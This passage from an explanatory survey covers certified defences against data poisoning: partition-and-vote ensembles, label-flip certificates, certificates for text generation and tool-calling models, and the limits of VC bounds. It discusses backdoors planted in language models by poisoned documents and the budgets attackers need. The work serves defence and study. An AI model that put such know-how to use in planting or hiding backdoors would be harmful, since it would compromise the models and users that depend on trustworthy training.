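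None of this contradicts the theorems on the coin. A coin has only one point, so a learner cannot confuse a task with a trigger. The theorems also assume that clean examples come from the same distribution as the test example, whereas Clarke and colleagues trained on lists and tested on conversation. Their results show that training a model on only a suspicious batch of data is not a reliable test of whether the batch is harmless.

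### Certificates for trained networks

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applied partition and vote to neural networks before the theory existed, and Gao and colleagues credit it with inspiring their theorem. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images, equal to about 0.8 percent of the 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, they certified at least half against nine inserted images, equal to about 0.02 percent of the 50,000 training images.

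Splitting the training set into more parts limits the adversary to a smaller share of the votes but leaves each network with less data. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), accuracy on clean data fell to just over 20 percent when Cora-ML, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, was split into 100 parts. Training the networks further on labels they predicted for themselves and one another raised it to between 70 and 80 percent in most cases. Wang and colleagues made each network more data-efficient by adding modified copies of its training images, which doubled the certified budget on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

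The standard certificate assumes that a single altered example gives the adversary full control of a network. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an adversary must flip to change each network's vote, then find the fewest total flips that change the overall result. With ten networks, the standard method can never certify more than five flips. On CIFAR-10, their method with ten networks certified up to 26.5 percent more flips for the median test image than the standard method did with 1,000 networks. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers only attacks that change labels.

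Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended certificates to text. A language model chooses one token at a time, and changing an early token can affect everything after it. They therefore certify two properties: that no token changes, and that a particular harmful output does not appear. The second property can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose 100 models split their votes 60, 30 and 10 among three tokens, and the third is harmful. An attacker can put the second token ahead by changing 16 votes, but must change 26 to put the harmful one ahead.

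Ghitu and Wicker certified the choices of a model that calls software tools against changes to as much as 0.5 percent of its training data. When up to nine examples could be changed, they could rule out harmful outputs in more than 90 percent of cases, over sequences of at least 20 tokens. The method mainly adds computation at prediction time, because every model in the vote has to run.

Using such a vote to train a whole language model would be far less practical. To certify a prediction against 250 poisoned documents, the winning token must lead by at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. If they shared the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, each would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original. The certificate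 assumes that a single poisoned document can change a model's vote. This may be far too cautious, since 100 documents were not enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in a single model. But the proof by Peinemann and colleagues shows that the assumption can't be dropped for every kind of model.

### Why VC bounds are uninformative for networks

The general bounds are uninformative even for simple rules on small images, because they exceed 1. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so linear rules that separate one kind of image from the rest have VC dimension 3,073. If the adversary alters one of the 50,000 training images, dη is about 0.06. The bound of 42dη for partition and vote is then 2.6, and the upper bound of Chornomaz and colleagues is about 34.

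A neural network's VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters. If there are 20 training tokens per parameter and each token counts as an example, altering one token makes dη at least about 0.05, and both upper bounds exceed 1 at every model size. Better constants would help, but the bounds would still have to cover every distribution, including those that assign random labels to points the network can label in every possible way. Photographs and text are much more regular than those distributions. Practical certificates avoid the problem by counting the votes cast by the trained networks.

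Those votes do follow the pattern of the coin, because predictions near a tie are the easiest to reverse. If 100 networks vote 52 to 48, the adversary needs to change only three votes, compared with 46 if they vote 95 to 5. Following one randomly chosen network limits the damage in the close case, since changing three votes lowers the probability of the original prediction only from 0.52 to 0.49. As with the coin, this method makes more errors on clean data when the majority is usually right.

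Random output alone does not protect a model. Souly and colleagues drew each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and the backdoors still worked because the poison had changed those probabilities. Ordinary training does not guarantee the stability that protects randomized learners in the coin problem. Gao and colleagues tested four kinds of model, including two kinds of neural network, and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning and that two standard techniques against overfitting did not help.

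### Arguments for and against worst-case models

The main argument for worst-case models is that a defender rarely knows what the poison looks like. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example, and none consistently stopped the attack. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that practical defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. A certificate holds for every attack within the budget, whether or not anyone can recognize the poison. Ghitu and Wicker found that voting also helps against real attacks, reducing the success rate of backdoors from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent.

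The main objection to the theory is that it assumes an implausibly powerful adversary. Unlike the adversary in the coin problem, someone who posts documents on the web sees neither the rest of the training data nor the questions that users will ask. Designing for the stronger adversary can greatly reduce accuracy, as the partitioned networks show. However, Blanc and Valiant concluded that hiding the training data from the adversary may not help much, and the attacker that Peinemann and colleagues studied sees none of it.

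The theory's adversary is too weak in one respect, because it can change the training sample but not the test example, whereas a backdoor attacker can also add a trigger to the input. A vote certificate still applies to an input with a trigger, since it depends only on how many networks the poison could have affected. But like any stability certificate, it does not show that the prediction is correct, and accuracy on clean test data is little evidence of accuracy on inputs with a trigger.
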